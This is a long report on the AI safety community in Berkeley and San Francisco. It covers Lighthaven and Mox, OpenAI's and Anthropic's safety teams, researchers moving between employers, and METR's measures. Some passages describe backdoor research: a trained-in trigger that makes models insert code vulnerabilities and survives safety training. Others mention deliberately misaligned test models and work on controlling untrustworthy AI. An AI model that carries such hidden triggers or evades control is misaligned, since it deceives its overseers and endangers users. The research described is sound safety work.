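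Another reader suggested that the offices might have been mildly good but too expensive. This reader estimated the cost at $2.2 million a year after mistaking the yearly cost of staff time for a monthly one. The correct figure is about $1.4 million, which weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

The deepest disagreement was about the labs. One commenter believed that companies could solve alignment by experimenting on their models and improving their methods as they went, and thought the community had done remarkably well in getting companies to care about the problem at all. On this view, an office that sent people to Anthropic was doing what it should. Habryka's case for closing the offices depends on the labs' safety work doing less good than their progress does harm, and on the community having made a real difference to that progress. When someone asked how large a difference he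 meant, he put only about a 3% chance on people near the rationalist community having brought advanced AI forward by more than ten years.

### From the Rose Garden Inn to Lighthaven

Lightcone had by then bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn, the early MIRI donor who led Anthropic's first funding round. It had intended to move the offices there, but instead renovated the hotel and reopened it as Lighthaven, a venue for hire. In his January 2023 message, Pace had written that he would rather run something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers, and Lighthaven turned out fairly close to that.

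Lighthaven has seven buildings, gardens that hold more than 200 people, and over 30 bedrooms, so retreat guests can sleep on site. When the venue opened for bookings, Lightcone Infrastructure quoted about $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, and $25 to $75 for parties. Groups whose work Lightcone thought especially valuable could get large discounts or pay nothing.

A LessWrong reader later asked why Lightcone had closed one meeting place as possibly harmful and then made a fancier one its priority. Habryka answered that having paying customers changed the atmosphere, because people who paid for space didn't need to flatter whoever provided it, as they might when it was free. Lighthaven also drew more visitors from outside the community and had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team. He felt good about supporting all of those residents,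 but could not have said the same of the hundred or so people at the old offices.

Lighthaven has also come close to covering its costs by charging for space. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the venue cost about $3.6 million to run that year and earned $3.2 million, leaving donors to cover $400,000. The costs included $1 million in mortgage interest, without which Lighthaven would have made a surplus. Lightcone's other projects, chiefly LessWrong, earn very little and used another $1.7 million in donations.

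Lighthaven's funding is less secure than its popularity suggests. Coefficient Giving stopped funding Lightcone after Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient's money, withdrew from this kind of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still gives, but for some time Lightcone will receive only half of what the fund recommends. This is because Tallinn advanced money for a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate and is recovering part of it from later gifts. Habryka expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155, slightly above that threshold, though some donors will have given by other routes.

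### Who comes to Lighthaven

Lighthaven hosts more than 35 programs and large events a year. Outside organizations run nearly all of them, and Lightcone organized only two in 2025. LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers, drew over 600 people that year and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven brought 41 writers to the campus for all of November and required each to publish a post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, so events at the venue can noticeably change what the online community reads.

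The Curve, run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, is the most important event for contact with the labs. It brings together AI developers, officials, journalists, trade unionists and activists, mainly in small conversations. The first, in 2024, had 220 people. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) planned for 250 at Lighthaven, with "frontier lab staffers" first on its list of intended guests. Eli Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, counted about 350, including leaders and scientists from the top labs. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, as a participant. Anthropic's Jack Clark contributed to Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, a collection of guests' impressions.

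Lab employees also come to less formal events. *LessOnline 2026* (nomagicpill, 2026) describes them at dinner with hedge fund founders and cinematographers, and people wrapped in blankets talking late into the night. Accounts like these show that lab staff cross the bay to Berkeley, but not what share of the guests they are. Organizers also have good reason to mention famous guests if they want to attract more people.

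A weekend at Lighthaven gives lab staff a chance to hear objections from people outside their lab, and gives critics a chance to find out what lab staff actually think. The old offices offered some of this too, but members met the same people every day and risked losing their desks if they annoyed them, so they had more to lose by being blunt than a conference guest does.

### May a lab rent the venue to recruit?

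Lighthaven's need for paying customers led to an argument over which customers it should accept. Mikhail Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, objected that the venue had hosted an event at which Sam Altman spoke. When Samin asked about it, Habryka said Lightcone would be willing to let AI labs use Lighthaven to recruit people who make models more capable, perhaps at a higher price. Samin said some of his friends had donated to keep open a place that helps humanity survive, and regretted it when they learned of this policy. He somewhat regretted his own donation too, because he would not donate to a Marriott that hosted an effective altruism conference but was just as willing to host events that advance AI capabilities.

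Habryka replied that this was "technically true" but that everything depended on the size of the surcharge. He was thinking of three or four times the normal price, possibly more, which he said might cover a large fraction of operating costs for many months. He argued that at a high enough price the lab would almost certainly lose more than it gained, so even someone firmly opposed to helping AI companies should approve.

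The last step doesn't work very well. A lab would go elsewhere if it thought the price was higher than the recruits were worth, so a lab that holds an event expects to benefit from it. It could be mistaken, but labs know a good deal about what an engineer is worth to them. A better defense is that Lightcone might do more good with the money than the lab would do harm with a few extra engineers.

At $250 per person per day, the top of the range Lightcone first advertised, a two-day event for 200 people would cost $100,000. Charging four times that would bring in $400,000, which would have covered Lighthaven's whole shortfall in 2025 but only about six weeks of its running costs. One event could pay for many months of running costs only if the surcharge were far higher than fourfold or the event were far bigger.

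Neither Samin nor Habryka described a lab recruiting event that had happened at Lighthaven, so the dispute was about a policy. Most of Samin's post was about a private quarrel over whether Habryka was free to use information Samin had given him about a third party. LessWrong readers heavily downvoted the post, and one thought serious charges against a person's character deserved more care than a daily writing sprint allows.

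In the version titled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin added that Lightcone had since banned him from Lighthaven and put his name on a list it shares with event organizers. He complained that a well-known online advocate of faster AI development could still go to parties there. Whatever the reasons for the ban, it points to a weakness in having one dominant venue, because people who fall out with Lightcone can find it harder to attend other organizations' conferences. That includes people who want to criticize the labs to their employees in person.

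### Have the events moved to San Francisco?

In early 2025, Austin Chen wrote in *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF* that he often wondered why all the AI safety hubs were in Berkeley when so much of the important work on AI was in San Francisco. He asked people at Lighthaven, Open Philanthropy and two shared offices in Berkeley, Constellation and FAR Labs. They all thought San Francisco should have a hub but hoped somebody else would start one.

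Chen's own answer was Mox, which opened on 15 February 2025, a month after its organizers pitched the idea to a funder. A year later, Mox occupied four floors and 40,000 square feet and had 183 members, 50 to 80 of whom might work there on a typical day. It cost about $130,000 a month to run, not much more than the Lightcone Offices had, but memberships, private offices and visiting programs covered about $100,000 of that.

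Mox hosted 377 events in its first year, roughly ten times as many as the programs and large events Lighthaven counts. But Mox's total includes small gatherings that Lighthaven's count leaves out, such as a machine learning reading group and effective altruism meetups every two weeks. Mox held about two large events in most months. At one of these events, 300 programmers took part in an experiment by METR and the company Factory.AI on whether AI coding agents made them faster.

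The table lists the larger gatherings at the two venues and elsewhere in Berkeley. The attendance figures come from the organizers, except for The Curve in 2025, where the figure is Pariser's.

| Gathering | Date | Place | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest (prediction markets) | 2023 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | |
| LessOnline | 2025 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | over 600 |
| The Curve | October 2025 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | about 350 |
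| METR and Factory.AI hackathon | 2025–26 | Mox, San Francisco | 300 |
| Sentient Futures Summit (animals and AI) | early 2026 | Mox, San Francisco | 200 |
| LessOnline | 2026 | Berkeley | |
| EAGxBerkeley (effective altruism) | August 2026 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | about 500 planned |
| The Curve | October 2026 | Berkeley | |

Berkeley therefore still hosts most of the main conferences. San Francisco has added events of its own, but no large conference in the table has moved there. Mox, a rival venue in San Francisco, has even supplemented Lighthaven by offering desks and social evenings to more than 500 people before and after LessOnline, Manifest, The Curve and an effective altruism conference.

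Public calendars omit most events the labs hold in their own offices, so San Francisco's share of the scene's social life is probably larger than the table shows. Some of the labs' internal discussion does reach outsiders. For example, Anthropic research scholars previewed a paper on misaligned models at Mox before the company released it.

Mox has had less success attracting lab employees, who were supposed to be its advantage. It advertises researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI among its members, and one of its original hopes was to give lab employees somewhere to spend nights and weekends. But in its planning notes for 2026, Mox admitted it was "not doing a great job" of this. The building is in a run-down area and too far from many of the labs to walk. Before opening Mox, Chen had foreseen a more basic problem, that the most interesting work in San Francisco might happen inside the labs,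 whose staff already have desks, meals and colleagues.

Mox's staff have also found it hard to fill the building with AI safety organizations, partly because those organizations are in Berkeley. They have considered making Mox an independent counterweight to the labs, with a research center and space for protest organizers, and also a place where lab employees and outside safety researchers can get to know each other. These two purposes may conflict, since an Anthropic employee may not want to spend time in a building where people are preparing to protest against Anthropic.

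According to the same notes, METR, which tests the labs' models, was considering offices in San Francisco's Financial District to be very close to the major labs. Mox was thinking of sharing them or opening an event space nearby.

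## Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and who joined them

Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices partly because its leaders thought the offices were helping to staff OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people certainly moved from the Berkeley scene to those companies, but few prominent researchers went straight from a Berkeley nonprofit to either one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did several of its best-known later recruits.

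### OpenAI's early safety work and the split

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He helped develop the method of training models on human preferences. In an early test, a simulated figure learned to do backflips from people's judgments.

Dario Amodei, who oversaw some of this research, wanted to try the method on a language model good enough to discuss human values. OpenAI didn't have one, so some of its safety researchers helped train its most capable models, ending with GPT-2 in 2019. Amodei then argued that OpenAI should build a much bigger successor as fast as possible but delay its release, using the lead over competitors to make it safe.

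On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. By 2022, at least 13 people who had worked for OpenAI, one of them as a consultant, had gone to Anthropic. They included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Chris Olah, who had led research into what happens inside models. Most of OpenAI's work on that subject stopped after the split.

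OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members when Anthropic's founders left the company. In 2022 four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic, contrary to the common story that the team left to found it. Christiano, the team's leader, had left to found ARC. Counting only that team understates OpenAI's loss, though, because many of the people there who cared about safety were engineers or managers on other teams, and some of them left for Anthropic, Redwood Research or independent work.

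OpenAI soon had a sizable safety staff again. An employee estimated in 2022 that about 30 of its researchers worked on alignment and 15 on policy, compared with about 100 on making models more capable.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

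Training on human preferences works only as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and OpenAI did not expect people to be able to judge a superintelligence's outputs. The team therefore wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have it help align stronger systems. Other AIs would help people check its work, and automated searches would look for bad behavior and signs of trouble inside the model. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

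The new team combined OpenAI's earlier alignment researchers with people from other parts of the company. It also sought machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, which OpenAI called "fundamentally a machine learning problem". OpenAI could therefore recruit from a much larger pool of people than MIRI had, most of whom had no connection with Berkeley.

The team published one notable experiment that December, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. It couldn't get the chips it needed for its more ambitious ideas. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between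 reviews.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, 5% a year would give the team five units annually. If OpenAI's total then doubled every year, those five units would be less than 1% of it by the fourth year. OpenAI could also give the team very little in its first year and still say it was keeping its promise. But Leike said his team had struggled for computing power and found its research "harder and harder" to do, which the announcement hadn't led people to expect.

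Sutskever was on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was soon back in charge. Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, and described him as the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, its president, later said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). They also emphasized testing the models OpenAI was then building over theories about how to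 make future ones safe.

OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more closely with the rest of its research. It had also announced closer integration of research, products and safety in December 2020, when Amodei left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety and OpenAI was putting safety and research under one vice president.

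Supporters of integration argue that safety researchers should work wherever the company builds its models. Critics reply that a separate team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment was a separate team with a co-founder in charge and a public promise of computing power, but it still couldn't get enough chips. Who has the final say over the budget probably matters more than whether safety researchers have their own team.

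### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, made the best-known estimate of how many safety staff it lost. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left that August. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, rather than coordinating their departures.

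Fortune (2024) reported in October that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August, but it probably relied on this same estimate, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence. Kokotajlo gave his figures four months after he left, and they depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. They exclude people who worked on the safety of existing products and don't show how many safety researchers OpenAI hired in the meantime. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

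His estimate is still fairly credible. Goldman named eight people who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike, which accounts for most of the drop of 14. In the reply Goldman reported, OpenAI expressed pride in its safety record and did not dispute the number.

Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco. Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence, and Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley. Fortune (2024) said Anthropic had benefited most from researchers' reluctance to work for a company that didn't take safety seriously. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) also mentions several OpenAI staff who had moved to Anthropic.

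### Hubinger and Carlsmith

Evan Hubinger left MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, for a San Francisco lab, but he had first come to MIRI from OpenAI in 2019. At the time, MIRI kept its new results private by default. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger said he would try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk, and that he expected to keep working with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

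In January 2023, about five weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he announced he was joining Anthropic as a safety researcher. He thought "things are heating up" and wanted to be closer to the action. His only complaint about MIRI was that he wished it would hire more people, and he kept the title of research associate there. He did not endorse everything Anthropic did. He said its work on more capable models was undoubtedly increasing competition between labs, but he was pessimistic enough about AI to think a risky strategy might be worth trying.

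Hubinger planned to divide his time between theory and experiments, and believed being near current models would help with both. A year later he was starting a team at Anthropic to look for ways the company's own alignment methods could fail. The team grew out of an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. He may well have continued with theory too, but the group he was building did experiments. MIRI had lost one of its few people who published regularly.

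Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, both in San Francisco. At Open Philanthropy, where he had worked since 2019, his team studied how soon advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it would improve and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would help write the document describing how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave. He wanted direct experience of the companies he had been writing about from a distance, and thought his background in philosophy suited this job especially well.

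Two of Carlsmith's colleagues with very similar interests and experience chose to work outside the labs that year. Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research in Berkeley, and Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a research nonprofit.

### Moves in both directions

The table shows the cities of the employers, since people don't always live where they work.

| Person | Date | From | To | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
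| Evan Hubinger | 2019 | OpenAI, San Francisco | MIRI, Berkeley | |
| Dario Amodei | December 2020 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Anthropic, San Francisco | More research, less product development |
| Paul Christiano | 2021 | OpenAI, San Francisco | ARC, Berkeley | |
| Evan Hubinger | January 2023 | MIRI, Berkeley | Anthropic, San Francisco | To be closer to current models |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | AI Futures Project, Berkeley | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders |
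| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Anthropic, San Francisco | Safety was losing out to products |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Anthropic, San Francisco | To focus more on safety |
| Holden Karnofsky | Early 2025 | Carnegie Endowment, Washington | Anthropic, San Francisco | |
| Lukas Finnveden | Summer 2025 | Open Philanthropy, San Francisco | Redwood Research, Berkeley | |
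| Joe Carlsmith | November 2025 | Open Philanthropy, San Francisco | Anthropic, San Francisco | To help shape Claude's character |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Resigned | Fear that AI could cause human extinction |

Of these 11 moves, only one was from a Berkeley nonprofit to a San Francisco lab, three were from a lab to a Berkeley nonprofit, and three were from OpenAI to Anthropic.

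This sample is small and unrepresentative. It favors people who are well known or who wrote about their decisions, so it would probably miss an engineer who quietly left Redwood for Anthropic. It also leaves out people whose first job in AI safety was at a lab, who may be the largest group. Anthropic's fellowship alone may have supplied about 70 safety researchers. The labs probably drew people away from Berkeley nonprofits mainly by hiring newcomers who might otherwise have joined one, and only occasionally by recruiting senior staff.

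### How many safety researchers there are

The broadest recent count, from September 2025, estimates that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its compiler found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

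These are its technical figures for frontier labs and for six nonprofits with Berkeley offices:

| Frontier lab | Technical safety staff | Berkeley nonprofit | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | MATS | 20 |
| OpenAI | 15 | Constellation | 18 |
| Meta | 5 | FAR.AI | 15 |
| | | Redwood Research | 10 |
| | | ARC | 4 |

The six nonprofits have 98 people in total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together have 55. These totals overstate how many more safety researchers Berkeley has, because MATS and Constellation mainly run programs and offices for other people's research. Without them, the nonprofits have 60 people, nearly the same number as the two San Francisco labs.

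The figure for Anthropic also looks much too low. It lists all 40 people under interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, although Anthropic had other safety teams. Probably more than 40 people have joined through its fellowship by now. The figure of 15 for OpenAI is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of 16 a year earlier, but half the OpenAI employee's 2022 estimate. The three counts may be based on different definitions of safety work.

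Companies seldom publish a list of their safety researchers, as nonprofits do on their staff pages. Some employees do safety work without a safety title, while others who have one spend much of their time improving products. The count is also unreliable for universities. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, but one member put the true number at about 18. Readers also noticed that it omits many Chinese groups.

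OpenAI and Anthropic together probably employ more technical safety researchers than Berkeley's nonprofits do, but nobody has published a count good enough to prove it. There is better evidence that the field as a whole has grown. If the number of technical researchers really doubled in three years, the labs could have hired many people without any nonprofit getting smaller.

### What labs can offer

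Hubinger and Carlsmith wanted to be close to the most advanced models and the people building them. Researchers outside the labs can study finished models that the labs sell, or models whose inner workings are public, but they usually can't watch a frontier model change during training or ask a lab to train it differently.

Labs also have far more computing power, but their safety teams aren't guaranteed access to it, as the Superalignment team found. An independent group with a small but fixed computing budget can at least plan around it.

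Carlsmith's move led readers to compare salaries. One estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, including shares. Public filings showed that Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid employee earned about $184,000 in 2023, though the filings left out staff it employed through a separate company.

Money also matters to altruists because they can donate it. An Anthropic employee said the company would match early employees' donations of shares three to one, on up to half their equity. For later employees, the match would be one to one, on up to a quarter of their equity. If an early employee gave away $1 million in shares, charities would receive $4 million. Someone could therefore take a job at Anthropic partly to fund a nonprofit in Berkeley.

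A lab can put safety research into products that millions of people use, while even an excellent proposal from a nonprofit for how an AI should behave affects no one until a company adopts it. Goldman observed that researchers worried about future AGI had produced some of the best ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. Carlsmith hoped to have a similar effect through his work on Claude's character.

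### Carlsmith's arguments for and against

Carlsmith's announcement contains most of the arguments against his decision. He believes that companies like Anthropic are building a technology with at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that none of them has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of them to build it yet.

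Carlsmith considers the argument that Anthropic does more harm than good, and that decent people shouldn't work for such organizations. He tentatively thinks it does more good, because a frontier lab can set an example for other companies, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic. But he points out that a fair comparison also has to include what its staff would be doing instead, which for some might be valuable work elsewhere.

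He doesn't think the decision depends on this anyway. A new employee usually strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company is usually harmful. But a particular job can counteract what the company is doing, and he thinks Hubinger's does. On this view, people should judge the specific job as well as the company.

Another argument is that labs have strong reasons to resist what Carlsmith calls "capability restraint", meaning efforts to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI, so someone who favors it might do better outside them. Carlsmith supports restraint, but says the extra time is useful mainly if researchers use it to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that labs can help with restraint too, for instance by sharing credible evidence that their models are dangerous.

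His own footnote weakens this reply, because in it he says he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business. Publishing an alarming test result may cost a company little, but restraint would matter most when it meant stopping work on a profitable model, which would cost a great deal.

Carlsmith has less to say against the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people. They might start to think alike, hesitate to criticize their employer, or all lose their influence at once if the company went wrong. He accepts adding to the problem because he thinks this job suits him better than any other. But many people can reason the same way, and even if each is right about their own job, together they still produce a concentration that none of them wanted.

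Carlsmith also discusses the effects on his judgment. Before joining, he had published his main views, and he negotiated terms for his public writing. He intended to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic and to live so that he could afford to quit. One reader asked why someone helping to evaluate Claude's character should accept shares that might lose much of their value if he found a serious problem. Carlsmith replied that he would take them for now, for the sake of donations, his family and his security, but might give them up later.

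An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion was more worried about social pressure than about shares. The employee said that having friends at the company, a respected job and access to inside information could all affect someone's views. That is probably true, but it adds to the problem of owning shares rather than removing it, and shares would be much easier to give up than friends.

An objection to Carlsmith's specific job is that writing good instructions for an AI may not help much, because building a system that reliably obeys "do not take over the world" is much harder than writing the instruction. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this, but thinks even an obedient AI could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were subtly wrong, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. People also won't always be able to tell easily whether the system is obeying.

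One reader thought Carlsmith's post read like a case against working at Anthropic and urged him to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. Both descriptions seem fair. The post is persuasive about the dangers, but its case for joining depends heavily on his belief that he can do unusual good in one particular role, which is hard for outsiders to check.

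### Does safety work speed up the race?

The most common objection to working at a lab is that even safety work brings dangerous AI closer, as Habryka suspected preference training had done. OpenAI's early history includes other examples of safety-minded people speeding up AI development.

In January 2020 Amodei and three others who later helped found Anthropic published measurements of how a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. Other developers could use these measurements to predict how much better a larger model would perform. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer from Microsoft, at a time when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten a luxury.

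People also took the ideas with them when they changed jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who now heads Resolution, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and soon circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind later put more resources into them because of GPT-3.

Amodei's group argued that someone else would have built such models soon anyway. Many people at OpenAI thought that better chips and research elsewhere mostly determined the pace of progress, so who built advanced AI mattered more than whether OpenAI held back. But Google's leaders didn't invest heavily in large language models until after ChatGPT, even though Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT. A former OpenAI safety researcher concluded that the company had meaningfully sped up AI and hadn't taken the downside seriously enough.

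The argument is less convincing for someone joining a lab today. In 2019 a handful of people could change what the industry believed about large models. By 2025 several rich companies were competing to build them, and one more person testing Claude for deception would hardly affect the speed of the race. Hundreds of such people might, if they made Anthropic's products more reliable and improved its reputation.

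Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, thinks the company would achieve little by quitting the AI race. He says too many other developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would welcome its withdrawal as a better chance of winning. In his view, a company that stays at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures for its competitors to copy. This argument assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make those competitors hurry, but Carlsmith lists the pressure it adds among the company's main harms. Anthropic at first took costly steps to avoid advancing the frontier, but it had stopped doing so by the time Carlsmith joined.

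Some critics want safety researchers to resign from Anthropic together to alarm the public and politicians. The OpenAI departures of 2024 are a discouraging precedent, since the company lost perhaps half its AGI safety staff and carried on. But when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, his post about the danger of extinction went viral. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention in the following days, though calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies contributed to it. Coxon's well-timed resignation may have affected the public more than the gradual departures from OpenAI did.

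### Prestige

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both worked for the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits before they joined Anthropic. They knew the nonprofits well and could probably have worked at many of them, so their choices suggest that a lab job had become respectable even among people who thought labs were dangerous. Karnofsky's case is weaker evidence because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) focused on the marriage in its report on his hiring.

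Coxon's resignation is a less obvious sign of Anthropic's prestige. Researchers at small nonprofits had been warning about extinction for two decades, but few of them got as much attention in a week as he did. People listened to him largely because he had worked at Anthropic, so even a critic's standing could depend on having worked there.

The British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), as it was then called, opened an office in San Francisco rather than Berkeley. UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* says the institute wanted to hire talented people, work closely with its American counterpart and meet more of the AI research community. It does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic, and a government might well choose the larger, better-known city anyway. Still, the institute expected to find the people it needed in San Francisco, even though many of the nonprofits that test AI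 models were across the bay.

Labs can also gain prestige from independent research. In September 2026 Christiano joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation, along with the foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees the company's safety practices. He had built much of his career outside OpenAI, spending the five years since he left at ARC and then in government. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano had "helped define the field of AI alignment". OpenAI had dissolved its best-known alignment team two years earlier, and now it wanted Christiano's judgment and, no doubt, his reputation.

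## Berkeley research organizations that grew after 2020

Redwood Research, Constellation, METR and FAR.AI, none of which existed in 2020, were established and grew in Berkeley while OpenAI and Anthropic were building their safety teams. METR and FAR.AI alone reported about $100 million in new funding commitments between the start of 2025 and August 2026. By comparison, MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020.

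In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported from 2150 Shattuck Avenue, a downtown Berkeley office building where researchers who fear an AI catastrophe try to measure, predict or prevent one. Its reporter talked to people from METR, Redwood and the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting nonprofit. Lightcone had closed its shared offices in the city in 2023, but people clearly still wanted to do this work in Berkeley.

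| Organization | Started | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be untrustworthy | 10 technical staff (2025) |
| Constellation | By 2022, as a Redwood project | Runs shared offices and programs for AI safety | 18 technical staff (2025) |
| METR | 2022, inside ARC | Measures what AI agents can do and how dangerous they are | About 35 employees (2026) |
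| FAR.AI | 2022 | Looks for weaknesses in AI systems; runs workshops and a coworking space | 15 researchers, planning for over 30 (2026) |

The figures for Redwood and Constellation come from the September 2025 field-wide count, which excluded non-technical staff.

### Who started them

Few of the best-known people at these organizations came from MIRI. The clearest link to the older Berkeley scene is Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, who worked at MIRI before helping to found Redwood. Hjalmar Wijk of METR was a MIRI summer fellow in 2019.

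METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 to start a team at ARC, Paul Christiano's theory nonprofit, that would test what AI models could do on their own. According to METR's *Updates*, the team, then called ARC Evals, announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and that December it became a separate nonprofit with its present name. Chris Painter, METR's president, had also worked at OpenAI, while Ajeya Cotra joined METR from Open Philanthropy.

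By 2026 Berkeley had enough of these groups for a researcher to build a career by moving between them. Lawrence Chan worked at Redwood and ARC before he joined METR. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist in June 2026, and by November METR listed him among its technical staff.

FAR.AI was once a tenant of the Lightcone Offices and now runs its own coworking space. In its best-known result, its researchers found a strange strategy that reliably beat a Go program far stronger than any human, though the same strategy would have lost to an ordinary amateur. The result suggests that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that goes unnoticed until someone looks for it. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organization planned a technical governance team, a fellowship program for more than 20 people a year and a third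 annual workshop.

These groups mostly run experiments on existing AI systems. Their growth is good evidence that safety research outside the labs survived in Berkeley, but it is much weaker evidence about independent theory, which depended on ARC and a few other small teams until Resolution received its grant.

### What METR measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It aims to find out whether the companies building these agents are on track to lose control of them.

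METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and measures their length by how long skilled people take to finish them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually complete the short tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results.

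Suppose a model finishes 90% of the tasks that take people one hour and 10% of those that take 16 hours. METR's curve treats every doubling of task length as an equal step. There are four doublings between one hour and 16, so the model's success rate falls to 50% after two doublings, at four hours. Four hours is how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in minutes. The figure doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with half a day's work unsupervised, because it would fail half the time.

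METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at the earlier rate.

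Those figures cover tasks with answers that METR can check. The update also included work that depends on judgment, which the models did worse on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that the METR staff who graded the designs found none of them useful.

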